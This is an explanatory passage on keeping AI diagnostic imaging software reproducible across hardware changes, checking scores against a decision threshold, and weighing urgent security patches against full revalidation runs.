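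UN Regulation No. 156 requires car makers to record the hardware and software configuration of approved systems before and after each update. They must keep their approval documents for at least 10 years after production of the vehicle type ends. The chips may well go off the market sooner, so a maker with complete records may still lack the hardware to run the approved software.

Storing a few complete workstations is the simplest precaution, though they can fail too. For an integer model, a simulator that matches the chip bit for bit may be better. Otherwise, the company has to rerun the case on newer hardware and allow for the difference. If the two machines' scores for any scan differ by at most 0.005, a new score of 0.31 means the old score was also below the threshold of 0.5. With a new score of 0.498, the rerun can't establish which side of the threshold the old score fell on, and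 the score saved at the time is the only good evidence. If the figure of 0.005 comes only from test scans, even the conclusion drawn from 0.31 isn't certain.

A cloud service can end up on a different platform from the original without anyone at the company noticing. The company should ask its provider for notice of hardware changes but shouldn't rely on getting it. At start-up, the software can read the processor's name and run 20 stored low-margin scans. If the scores don't match those saved for that machine type, the service should send new scans to a machine that passes.

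### Security patches and frozen configurations

Freezing a configuration keeps results repeatable, but it also leaves security flaws discovered later unpatched. An attacker who takes over a workstation could change any answer or shut the product down, which is much worse than a shift in the fifth decimal place. Freezing the software for years is therefore hard to defend on safety grounds.

Installing every patch immediately has its own risks. The FDA warns that an operating system upgrade can have unintended effects on drivers. GPU driver releases often combine security fixes with other changes, so a company can't assume that a driver patch "solely" strengthens cybersecurity.

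The company can reduce this conflict by automating its comparison. At 10 seconds a scan, 3,200 scans take about nine hours, so the company can have a result by the next morning for a patch that arrives in the afternoon. Much of the remaining delay comes from paperwork, which the company can shorten by agreeing in advance who may approve a patch that passes.

The company can also reduce the number of patches that need the full test. If the web server and login page run separately from the model, the company can usually release fixes to them after ordinary software tests. A long-term support version of the GPU driver, if the chip maker offers one, is a good choice because it receives security fixes with fewer other changes.

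If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, even one night may be too long to wait for the full test before installing the patch. The hospital can disconnect the workstation from outside networks while the test runs, or have radiologists read scans without the software. Reading without it could delay urgent bleeds if the software normally moves them to the front of the queue. When neither option is practical, the company could run the 200 low-margin scans first, which takes about half an hour, install the patch if they pass, and finish the full test overnight. It should keep the old version ready but restore it only on a disconnected machine, because that version still has the flaw.
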